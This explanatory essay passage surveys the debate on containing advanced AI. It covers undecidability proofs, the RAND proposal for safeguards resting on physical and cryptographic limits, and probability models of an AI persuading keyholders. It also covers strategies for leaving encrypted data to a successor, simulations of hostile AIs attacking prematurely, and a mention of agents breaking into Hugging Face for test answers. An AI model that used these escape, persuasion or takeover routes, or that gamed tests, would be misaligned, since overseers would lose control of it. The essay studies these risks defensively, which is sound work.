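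Alfonseca and colleagues point out that isolation has a drawback too, because people get no benefit from a completely isolated AI. Once an AI's answers reach a reader, somebody has to judge whether acting on them is safe. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) compare a chatbot that leads a person to do something dangerous to a program that passes instructions to another machine, and conclude that nobody can verify the chatbot's output in general. But a keeper can limit what the answers may contain, or refuse to act on any unverified answer.

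### Whether an AI has to run arbitrary programs

Many press reports took the 2021 paper to mean that nobody could design a complex AI without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied in February 2021 with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the theorem but objects that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. In the same way, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

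Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program does what it should, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not give people the help they want with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face but does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but nobody calls people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to work out for reasons.

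CSER's logic is sound. A system with the ability to run any program will not necessarily run the ones that defeat a checker, and its designers can remove that ability. CSER also says that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, which it regards as a great potential source of risk.

Since then, however, developers have mostly gone in the other direction. AI agents now routinely write and run code, and Franco and Gershenson trace the problem to this ability. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, but an agent that can run programs on a general-purpose computer is subject to the halting problem. In their simplest example, an agent runs one tool and, if that tool ever finishes, runs a dangerous program. The agent's rule is fully known, but no general method can determine which inputs are safe. Restricting the agent to a list of approved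 tools doesn't solve this if the list includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code it receives, because the dangerous program can then be passed to it as data.

The question becomes decidable when time, memory and the amount of text the agent can consider are limited. Franco and Gershenson show that it is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

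Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, are more hopeful. They agree that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, and propose building AI systems only from parts and operations that engineers have proved to have the desired property. In their simplest design, the model always finishes, and a judge program then examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. A model that works in a loop, as agents do, might never finish, so the designers must force it to stop after a fixed number of steps. The journal version is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but the researchers acknowledge that guaranteed stopping only makes alignment possible to check and does not make a system aligned. They consider writing the judge the main practical difficulty. The way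 the parts are combined also needs its own proof, since agents that are safe separately can be unsafe as a group, as Franco and Gershenson show.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this approach covers only a single fixed system, while an advanced AI may rewrite itself. No algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next modification. Having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor capable of the job would also need checking.

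Gumbau Mezquita's result comes closest of all this formal work to the problem of a successor, because it means that people can't assume a certificate for one version of a system will hold for the next. But the successor in that proof is just a changed program, and it need not contain any information about its predecessor. A keeper can also respond as before, by refusing to run each new version until it has passed a separate check. Gumbau Mezquita treats boxing and similar measures as permanent sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, which fairly describes what such a keeper gives up.

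### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Roman Yampolskiy, who helped write the container guidelines of 2016 and 2017, goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method, and that at best they can make it safer, but never completely safe.

Part of Yampolskiy's argument is a paradox in which an AI that follows every order literally is told "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order, so he concludes that people do not have complete control of it. The paradox shows that nothing, including a calculator or a loyal soldier, can carry out a contradictory order. A system that ignored such orders could still be under control in every way that matters for safety. Yampolskiy later accepted much of this criticism. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy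 (2021) list the uncontrollability result as proven only "under degenerate conditions" and note that the same proof would show that people can't control other people, or even themselves. They list uncontainability as fully proven, but describe it as the inability to prevent harm by recognizing a superintelligence's intent ahead of time. That description doesn't cover measures that work without recognizing intent, such as cutting the system's channels to the outside world.

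The 2020 paper also draws on Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalization of Turing's result. The theorem implies that no procedure can test arbitrary programs for safety, or for any other property of their behavior that some programs have and others lack. Yampolskiy says safety researchers "correctly argue that we don't have to deal with an arbitrary" AI, since people can design one with the properties they want, but he doubts that they will. He puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI at about 1%, because a leading machine learning conference might have 10,000 participants and its safety workshop 100. If those researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance that people will face what is in effect an arbitrary program.

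Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build such a system or how. The underlying worry is more convincing than the number, because developers do not build today's models from parts they have proved safe. But the worry is a prediction about what developers will choose to do, and Rice's theorem does not support it. Even a keeper given an arbitrary AI could decline to run it.

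## The view that physical and mathematical limits make containment possible

Turing's theorem limits what people can work out about an AI, but physics and mathematics also limit what an AI can do. However intelligent it is, it can't guess a truly random number more often than chance allows, and it can't send a signal faster than light. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), a report from the American policy research organization RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building safeguards on limits like these. They hypothesize that such safeguards could be reliable enough to protect important systems even from a superintelligence. They accept that perfect containment may never exist, and aim instead to make an attack slow and expensive and to give people a good chance of noticing it.

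Some safeguards based on physical or mathematical limits work just as well when an opponent knows how they work, which makes them well suited to containing a successor. If a random password kept the earlier system out, people can choose a new one at random, and studying the old one will not help the successor guess it. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) explains that cryptographers don't consider a scheme secure unless it can withstand an enemy who has obtained one of the encryption machines. Such an enemy may know everything about the design except the key.

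Most of the proposal concerns hardening, so it could work wherever the AI is. Otto Barten, who writes about existential risk from AI and is otherwise critical of the RAND report, sees this as a major advantage. Hardening would also protect against people who misuse AI, including anyone who downloads a model and removes its safety measures.

### The components of a safeguard

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four components from security engineering. Primitives are basic building blocks that rest on physics or mathematics, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves or a cipher. Protocols are the rules for combining primitives, such as the steps by which two people agree on a key. Practices keep a protocol usable in the real world, for example by settling who may hold the key and how often they change it. A threat model describes precisely what the attacker can do, so people can ask whether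 a safeguard is secure against those abilities instead of arguing about whether a superintelligence is all-powerful.

The primitives draw on limits from information theory, computational complexity and the physical world. Information theory concerns how much anyone can learn from data, since no amount of intelligence can extract a fact the data do not contain. Computational complexity concerns how many steps it takes to solve a problem. Physical limits mean that an AI that has thought of a weapon still needs materials, energy and time to build it.

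Physics also sets a minimum on the energy that computing uses. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A strong modern cipher has 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys. Even if an ordinary computer used only that much energy on each key, trying them all would take more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. This rules out trying every key in turn, but a mathematical shortcut would avoid most of that energy use.

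The hypothesis is only that intelligence can't remove the limits behind the primitives. Safeguards built on sound primitives can still fail if the protocol is careless or people get tired of following it. Barten's first objection is about such failures. The RAND report suggests that many existing safeguards against human intruders might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI, and he replies that people have already beaten several of them. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, reached air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. A shielded room doesn't help if somebody persuades a person inside to carry the information out. Restricting how much data an AI can send may not help either, since a dangerous message can be short.

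None of these examples breaks a law of physics. Radio waves still can't get through a well-built metal enclosure, and Stuxnet did not send a signal across empty space. The protocols and practices around the primitives failed. So Barten's examples don't refute the hypothesis about limits, but they are strong evidence against the suggestion that existing safeguards might be enough. If people with ordinary intelligence have got around a safeguard, nobody should expect it to hold against a superintelligence without major changes.

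### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. AIvan starts with modest abilities, such as finding keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. As they assume an increasingly capable AIvan, they add Faraday shielding, which blocks radio signals, and then post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. By the end, AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob rely on a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a string of truly random bits.

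Each layer makes AIvan spend more time, computing power or energy, and gives people more opportunities to detect it.

Alice and Bob know what AIvan can do at each stage, so they add the next layer in time. Real defenders may not know this about an AI, and might discover only after it had read their messages that it could break their cipher. To be safe against the strongest AIvan, they would need the last layer from the beginning.

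A cipher also protects a message only while it travels from one computer to another. If AIvan controls Alice's computer, it can read the message before she encrypts it. This matters for containment because companies increasingly run AI agents on the same machines that hold their secrets.

### Why a one-time pad reveals nothing

To use a one-time pad, Alice and Bob meet beforehand and share a long string of random bits, called the key. Alice writes her message as bits and pairs each one with the next bit of the key. She flips the message bit if the key bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the key bit is 0. Bob has the same key, so he can reverse the flips.

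Suppose the message bit is 0. The coded bit is then 0 if the key bit is 0 and 1 if the key bit is 1, and each happens half the time. If the message bit is 1, the coded bit is 1 when the key bit is 0 and 0 when the key bit is 1, again half the time each. The coded bit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message, and AIvan learns nothing by seeing it. If AIvan already thought there was an 80% chance that the message bit was 1, then after seeing a coded 1 it should calculate the chance as

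(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8,

which is what it believed before.

The same holds for longer messages. If AIvan intercepts 1101, Alice may have sent 1011 with the key 0110, or 0000 with the key 1101. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages produces 1101 under exactly one of the 16 equally likely keys. Trying every key would give AIvan a list of every possible message and no way to choose between them, and more computing power would only produce the list faster. SecurityWeek describes the one-time pad as the only type of cryptography provably resistant to mathematical attack.

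The proof holds only if the key is random, secret and at least as long as the message, and Alice and Bob never reuse it. If they encrypt two messages with the same key, AIvan can combine the coded messages to cancel out the key and see exactly where the original messages differ.

Alice and Bob need more than secrecy. AIvan can still see when Alice sends a message and how long it is, and it may be able to block or alter it. Flipping a coded bit flips the matching message bit, so if AIvan knew that a particular bit meant "keep the power off", it could reverse the order without reading it. Alice can guard against this by attaching a short code that she calculates from the message and some additional secret key bits. With a well-designed code, a forger's chance of success depends on the code's length and not on the forger's intelligence. Similarly, a single guess at a random 128-bit password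 has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, of being right, however intelligent the guesser is.

One-time pads are inconvenient because the key has to travel by a route AIvan can't intercept. So they could not secure ordinary internet traffic, where strangers need to communicate immediately, but they would suit a few sites that exchange short orders, such as instructions to shut down a data center. A courier carrying one gigabyte of random key could deliver enough for eight million orders of 1,000 bits each.

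### Safeguards that depend on a problem being hard

Most encryption lacks such a proof and relies instead on the belief that some mathematical problem takes too long to solve. Public-key encryption lets two strangers set up a shared secret over an open channel. RSA, a widely used form, depends on multiplication of two large prime numbers being easy, while recovering them from the result is apparently very hard. Nobody has proved that it must be hard, or, as Quanta Magazine notes, proved this for any other function that cryptographers use for this purpose.

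In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about hard problems. AFP interviewed Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, the computer scientists who first proposed it about 25 years ago, for *Shock, vindication, regret*. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names a position for three of the switches and is met if at least one of them is in its named position. The goal is to find a setting of the switches that meets every condition. Trying every setting takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, where *c* is some fixed number above zero.

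The AI systems found methods whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's method can also count the solutions, and that a formal check in the proof language Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time limit that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers had assumed the hypothesis was true, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Any arguments in those papers that relied on the hypothesis to show that another problem is hard no longer work.

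The refutation doesn't break any encryption in use, because a method can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow. For example, a method that solved 3-SAT puzzles with *n* switches in 2<sup>*n*/log₂*n*</sup> steps would refute the hypothesis. An attacker could use it to look for a 128-bit key by rewriting the search as a puzzle, but the puzzle would need extra switches for the cipher's intermediate steps. If it had 10,000 switches, the method would take about 2<sup>753</sup> steps, while trying every key takes at most 2<sup>128</sup>.

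The hypothesis also concerned only the worst case, while a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every randomly chosen key. The security of ciphers never followed from the hypothesis, so its refutation doesn't make them insecure. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, and RSA users compensate by choosing longer keys.

The result also does not settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Breaking a cipher is such a problem, because an attacker can check a guess by encrypting it and comparing the output with the ciphertext. Even a proof that P equals NP might not break a cipher in practice. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that this would depend on how efficiently people could actually solve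 the problems. Impagliazzo told AFP that the refutation would have no immediate consequences for almost everyone.

The overturning of the hypothesis does affect how far people should trust a safeguard that rests on expert opinion about how hard a problem is. Some experts, including Ryan Williams of MIT, had doubted the hypothesis, but hundreds of papers relied on it, and two AI systems overturned it at about the same time. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at mathematics than either system.

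Attacks on actual ciphers show the danger better. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) recounts how SIKE, a post-quantum method, passed early tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour of computing on an ordinary PC. In August 2026, researchers with help from AI published an attack on McEliece, which had survived for nearly 50 years. By their preliminary estimates, finding a key would take less computation than NIST's security thresholds require. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an improved attack on HAWK, another post-quantum candidate.

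On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a more surprising result about lattice cryptography, which hides information in grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two American post-quantum standards. The attack is useless in practice because the quantum computer would need more atoms than there are in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). At the key sizes people use, the attack is also much slower than known ones. However, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said the result lowers its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use. Three companion papers raised the company's confidence in lattices with less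 structure.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to stronger encryption. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in current encryption, and an official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. The details are secret, so outsiders can't judge how serious the discovery is. The NSA and two other government bodies said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

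Public-key encryption is more exposed than symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a secret key. Symmetric encryption only needs a function that scrambles its input thoroughly, and there are many ways to build one. Public-key encryption needs a problem with a special structure, and cryptographers know only a few. AI Frontiers quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who could imagine aliens clever enough at mathematics to break public-key encryption but found it unimaginable that anyone would break all symmetric encryption. His judgment isn't a proof, but it gives people designing a safeguard against a superintelligence a good reason to exchange keys in person when they can. A short symmetric key can then protect far more messages than a one-time pad of the same length.

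An earlier defeat could help a successor against encryption in one way. Intelligence agencies are thought to collect messages they can't read yet in the hope of decrypting them later, and an AI could do the same. Suppose the first system copies a company's encrypted security plans, fails to decrypt them, and leaves the files where a later system finds them. If the later system is better at mathematics, or has a quantum computer, it may be able to read them. Changing the key after the first incident would not help, because the copied files would still be encrypted as before. If the company had used a one-time pad and destroyed the key, the successor would not be able to read the files either.

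### Persuading the people who hold the keys

AIvan does not need to break a cipher if it can persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning routes around a security protocol. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that every attempt risks exposing the AI, so requiring several people to agree makes this route much harder. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, by contrast, each had sole authority to open the box.

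Suppose an AI can be released only if five people all agree, and it has a 30% chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that it persuades all five is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%. If a single argument works either on all of them or on none, the chance is 30%, so requiring five people to agree is no safer than requiring one.

Much also depends on how many people the AI has to persuade:

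| The AI needs to persuade | Independent decisions | One argument works on all or none |
|---|---|---|
| All five people | 0.24% | 30% |
| At least three of the five | 16% | 30% |
| At least one of the five | 83% | 30% |

The last row describes an off switch that works only if all five people press it, so the AI has to persuade just one of them not to. Requiring everyone's agreement therefore makes a lock safer but an off switch more dangerous. People would want everyone's agreement to release a system, but any one of them should be able to shut it down, even though this means accepting some unnecessary shutdowns.

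Real cases would fall somewhere between the two columns, and even a small chance of a shared weakness can account for most of the risk. If there is a 10% chance that the AI has to rely on an all-or-nothing argument, and the five people otherwise decide independently, its overall chance of persuading them all is about 3.2%, which is 13 times the independent figure. Doubling the group to ten people only reduces this to 3.0%. Once a group is large enough, it is better to make its members less alike than to add more of them. Five engineers who work for the same company, own its shares and read the same reports could easily be persuaded by the same argument.

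The number of attempts also matters. An AI that could start over with all five people every day, without anyone ever reporting it, would have about a 91% chance of succeeding within 1,000 days. If half of all refusals led to a report, and the first report ended the attempts, its chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 0.27%. This supports Vermeer and Heitzenrater's emphasis on detection, although it assumes that the people who receive a report act on it.

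A successor could do better than its predecessor at persuading keyholders, though not at guessing a random password. It might have transcripts showing which arguments nearly worked and who wavered. If this raised its chance of persuading each person from 30% to 60%, its chance of persuading all five independently would rise 32-fold, to about 7.8%. After an attempt, people should therefore replace the keyholders as well as the keys, and keep the new names secret.

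Barten considers resistance to persuasion the stronger part of the RAND report. He is not sure that people could make AIvan's chance of success vanishingly small, as the report claims they could. The calculations partly support his doubt, since the result depends mostly on how independent the decisions are, and nobody has measured that independence against a superintelligence.

### How much people would have to harden, and how fast

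Even a safeguard that works in principle takes time to install. Barten objects that the RAND approach seems to require AI to improve slowly, because people have to keep reassessing their security as its abilities grow. If a system went from manageable to superintelligent within months, most of this security work would come too late. RAND has separately studied ways to stop a rogue AI that has already spread, but hardening has to be in place before it spreads.

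The move to post-quantum encryption shows how long this can take, even with a clear threat and a published replacement. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to deal with the rest. Many applications and devices contain their own cryptography, so organizations have to update each one separately. In MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA warns that some components that devices use to check their own software may be impossible to update after purchase, in which case the only solution may be to buy new hardware.

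People can move faster when they are worried. The day after the NSA's warning, according to Mowshowitz, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common form of public-key cryptography. But they still had to make the change, and NIST has found that new algorithms historically take 10 to 20 years to come into general use.

Barten also lists things besides encryption that people would have to protect, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power plants, and self-driving cars that an attacker could turn into weapons. Much of this is connected to the internet, and he doubts that people could guard all of it with enough layers of protection. In a deliberately simple scenario, he imagines an AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens everyone else into submission. Such a threat would also defeat the rule that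 five people must agree, because it would put pressure on all five at once.

Defenders can deny an AI a decisive strategic advantage without preventing every attack. An AI that poisoned one city's water, for example, would cause a catastrophe but wouldn't gain the power to disempower humanity. But Barten's scenario shows that an AI might not need to control every weapon if it could do enough damage to make people give in. Nobody knows how much hardening would be enough, and the RAND hypothesis doesn't include a figure.

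Gruetzemacher, who builds on the RAND work, argues that partial hardening may still deter an AI by making it less certain that a takeover would succeed. But a patient system might respond by waiting. To deter it permanently, people would have to keep strengthening their defenses as its abilities grew, so that waiting did not improve its chances.

Barten's last technical objection is that a superintelligence might use undiscovered science. New physics couldn't invalidate the proof that the one-time pad is secure, because the proof is about probabilities. But people have to store the key somewhere, and an AI with a new way of seeing through shielding could steal it.

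An AI might also find a route that doesn't involve the protected systems. Locking up every explosive in the world in 1940 would not have prevented the invention of the atomic bomb. Barten gives the more exotic example of an AI that establishes itself in space and directs a large object at Earth, which cryptography could not stop. Physical limits would still slow such projects. The first atomic bombs took years of work and enormous factories, and anything on that scale would be hard to hide. But a superintelligence might need far less, and people can look for signs of a weapon only if they have some idea of what it requires.

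### Requirements that survive the objections

Some safeguards don't get weaker as an attacker becomes more intelligent, as the RAND hypothesis holds, and people can use them to protect a small number of critical things. They need keys generated by a physical source of randomness, on equipment that no AI designed or can reach. They also have to destroy used keys and any stored copies of the messages themselves. The machines at both ends need the same protection as the keys. This is practical for weapons or emergency shutdown orders, but not for a whole economy.

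For everything else, people will have to depend on ciphers that might fail, so they need to be able to replace them quickly. The 21 cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers recommended systems that allow this. They also recommended hybrids, which combine ciphers from different areas of mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. If two ciphers each had a 10% chance of failing over some period, and the failures were independent, a hybrid of both would have a 1% chance of failing. An AI that made progress across mathematics could make the failures less independent, just as a universal argument could make five keyholders' failures less independent.

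Mathematics can enforce a rule that several people must agree. In the simplest scheme, four people each receive a random key, and a fifth receives the password encrypted with all four keys in turn, as with a one-time pad. Any four of the five cannot learn anything about the password, so they could not give it to an AI even if it persuaded them to try. AI Frontiers describes a more flexible version in which any three of five organizations can reconstruct a key, so the system still works if two are unavailable. As the table shows, this flexibility raises the AI's chance of persuading enough people from 0.24% to 16%.

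Barten wants governments to reduce the number of people with access to dangerous weapons and critical infrastructure, lengthen the chain of people an AI would have to persuade, and track how well AI models can manipulate people, break into networks and acquire weapons. These measures don't depend on unproven mathematics, and governments could start on them now. They would make a takeover by known routes harder, even for a successor that had read about every previous attempt, but would do much less against a weapon nobody has thought of.

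## The view that people can learn from each defeat and stay ahead

Hardening has to be in place before an attack, but people can also learn from attacks that fail. Some researchers think people will learn at least as much from each defeat as the next AI does, and so could stay ahead of a series of increasingly capable systems.

The defenders have several advantages. They hold the full logs of the defeated system, while a successor built from scratch knows only what reaches it through training text or shared files. They can save a copy of the defeated system, run thousands of experiments from the same starting state, and examine it again years later with better tools. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, suggests saving copies for later study, though mainly so that people could one day work out what a cooperative AI had wanted and reward it. Developers also decide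 what the next system reads and which behavior its training rewards. Earlier AI systems can do much of this work.

People would have to guard a frozen copy, because a thief or a later AI could restart it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a successor may differ internally from the system people studied. The value of the advantages therefore depends on how many lessons carry over from one system to the next.

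### Trial and error before the critical try

The debate about those lessons goes back to *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in 2022. He thought people could overcome all of the dangers with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he did not expect people to get either. One of his examples is that for decades, most neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, used a complicated function called a sigmoid to set how strongly each unit responds to its input. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, worked much better. Yudkowsky expects people to face the first critical try with methods like the sigmoid, because they won't have had time to find the simple ones that work.

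Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a first critical try but argues that people can learn something about alignment before it. He wrote that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards, not yet met, for understanding the inside of AI models. He expects the lessons to carry over because developers train AI continuously as it becomes more intelligent, so no method has to keep working across one large jump from weak systems to strong ones.

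Christiano also doubts that a dangerous AI could hide its abilities until the last moment, because developers constantly train for impressive results and this training removes systems that hold back. People should have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design molecular machines. He compares training to animal breeding. He thinks that if the smartest friendly people carefully bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, this would probably work across the present range of human ability and might fail only far beyond it.

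The most important part of Christiano's case for containment is the help people could get from AI itself. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. People would not need to be as inventive as the AI, because in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one. But they would need enough time with AI at that level. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one writer accepts that improvement will be gradual but still expects a jump to superintelligence at the end, unless people interrupt it. If so, the plan depends on developers being able to stop once AI can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people.

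Christiano is not confident that people will use these opportunities. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if extremely powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were running on a server farm. His optimism is about what people can learn before such systems exist, so it doesn't support the idea that one could be contained.

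Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, had privately written a similar list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give people a chance to catch them and improve their methods. He also thought the market might force companies to solve some alignment problems early, since nobody could deploy a smart power grid that kept doing unsafe things. On the second point he disagreed with Christiano as well as Yudkowsky. Christiano's view seems better founded, because a company could make its grid reliable in everyday use without finding out how the AI would behave if it had a chance to take over.

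### Why some AI systems may attack too early

People can learn from an AI's defeat only if one happens. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) argues that reckless AI systems will be defeated. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets the whole team killed.

A hostile AI has to estimate how long it must prepare before it can win. This is very hard, and it can't wait forever, because people may discover it or a rival AI may act first. If many AIs make this estimate, the first to attack will be the one that most underestimates the time it needs. titotal illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 hostile AIs. Each needs ten years of preparation to have an 80% chance of winning, but their guesses vary around ten years with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, compared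 with about 7.5 years when there are only ten AIs.

The first attack is premature unless every AI guesses ten years or more. Each has a one-half chance of doing so, and the chance that all *n* do is (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 12.5% for three AIs, about 0.1% for ten, and practically zero for 1,000.

These figures assume that the AIs make independent mistakes, but systems trained on similar text with similar methods might all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors of any two AIs had a correlation of 0.9, the first of the 1,000 would attack after about eight years on average, and there would be about an 86% chance that its attack was premature. A thousand similar AIs would then be no more likely to produce a premature attack than three independent ones. A premature attack can also succeed, since an AI that attacks after eight years of preparation when it needed ten may still have a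 good chance of winning. People would therefore be safer if attackers greatly overestimated their readiness.

In a second simulation, developers release a series of AIs over five years. The preparation time an AI needs falls from ten years to one, and later AIs estimate it more accurately. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, and the median attacker falls 7.6 years short of the preparation it needed. But titotal also found a version in which a well-prepared AI attacks first. If the releases take 50 years and the preparation time falls from 100 years to one, even the overconfident early AIs plan to wait for decades, and a later AI with an accurate estimate attacks before they do. If the preparation time starts at 70 years instead, the first attack is premature again. Early failures are therefore least likely if a takeover looks hopeless even to reckless systems and then quickly becomes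 easy. titotal accepts that a sudden leap to superintelligence would also defeat the argument, but considers such a leap very unlikely.

How many failures people see would also depend on how common hostile AI is. If most systems are hostile, there should be many early attacks. If few are, there will be fewer warnings, but people will have many well-behaved systems to help them. The dangerous case is between these two, with a handful of hostile AIs that are all fairly good at judging whether an attack would succeed.

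An AI doesn't have to be hostile to cause a scare that people can learn from. titotal gives the example of a military drone that mistakes a paintball club for enemy soldiers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only after test answers, so they fit this part of the argument better than the simulations do.

The first AI to attack would probably be bad at both forecasting and attacking, so people might conclude that AI was no threat. titotal thinks a series of increasingly strong attempts would correct that impression. But public records of those failures would give later AIs a reason to wait, so people might learn most from the first few attempts and see fewer as the records grew.

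titotal draws a practical conclusion that does not depend on the numbers. People who worry about AI have given little thought to defeating a moderately capable system, because they assume that a sufficiently powerful one would win anyway. If weaker systems are likely to attack first, defenses that work only against weaker systems are worth building, since without them the first attempt might not be survivable at all.

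### Whether people will learn anything, or enough

The argument between Yudkowsky and his critics resumed in 2026 in the discussion of his essay about lost space probes and the Maginot Line, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One participant collected remarks by Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and others, and complained that they kept answering a claim Yudkowsky had not made.

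Another explained the complaint with a story about two painters. Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob replies that she is downplaying how much selling paintings helps to pay the rent. Bob's reply is true, but it doesn't tell Alice whether they will sell enough. Similarly, Yudkowsky asks whether people will learn enough from weaker AI systems, and saying that they will learn something doesn't answer his question.

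A third participant reread the 2022 list and concluded that the critics were more accurate than this suggests. Yudkowsky had written that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but elsewhere in the list he was extremely negative about how useful it would be. The participant thought Christiano had mildly exaggerated this negativity and Marks had summarized it fairly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the accusation of misreading missed the real disagreement. As he read them, the critics accept that there is a first critical try and also think people can learn from experiments before it. He thought they disagree with Yudkowsky about how far those lessons transfer to systems that could take over, and he saw nothing in the essay that could settle that question.

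Marks agreed, and restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some chance of a catastrophe from which people can't recover, and that preparation with weaker systems can change that chance substantially. People can use those systems for alignment research, get as much useful work from them as possible, and make the world more resilient. The benefit depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks expects this to repeat for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand the problem over to AI systems that can manage it from then on.

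Greenblatt seems right about what is in dispute, and neither side has measured it. A former aerospace engineer in the same discussion gave failure rates from another field, that of cubesats, which are very small satellites built from standard parts, often at universities. Of those launched up to about 2009, roughly half never made contact or stopped working within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer put this down mostly to companies that launched many identical satellites and to suppliers whose parts had already flown, so that one team's launch served as a test for another's.

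Some parts of a containment plan can also carry over from one AI to the next. The procedure for cutting power to a data center is much the same whichever AI is running there, so a rehearsal or an earlier shutdown is a fair test of whether the staff can carry it out. A monitor that depends on how one model reasons is less likely to carry over.

Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that lessons from one step will apply to the next. Another participant imagined someone who fears that a nuclear weapon of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, would not make the full-sized test any safer unless people learned something from the smaller explosions about when the atmosphere ignites. Anyone who relies on step-by-step learning about AI should likewise be able to explain what they learn from each step about the next.

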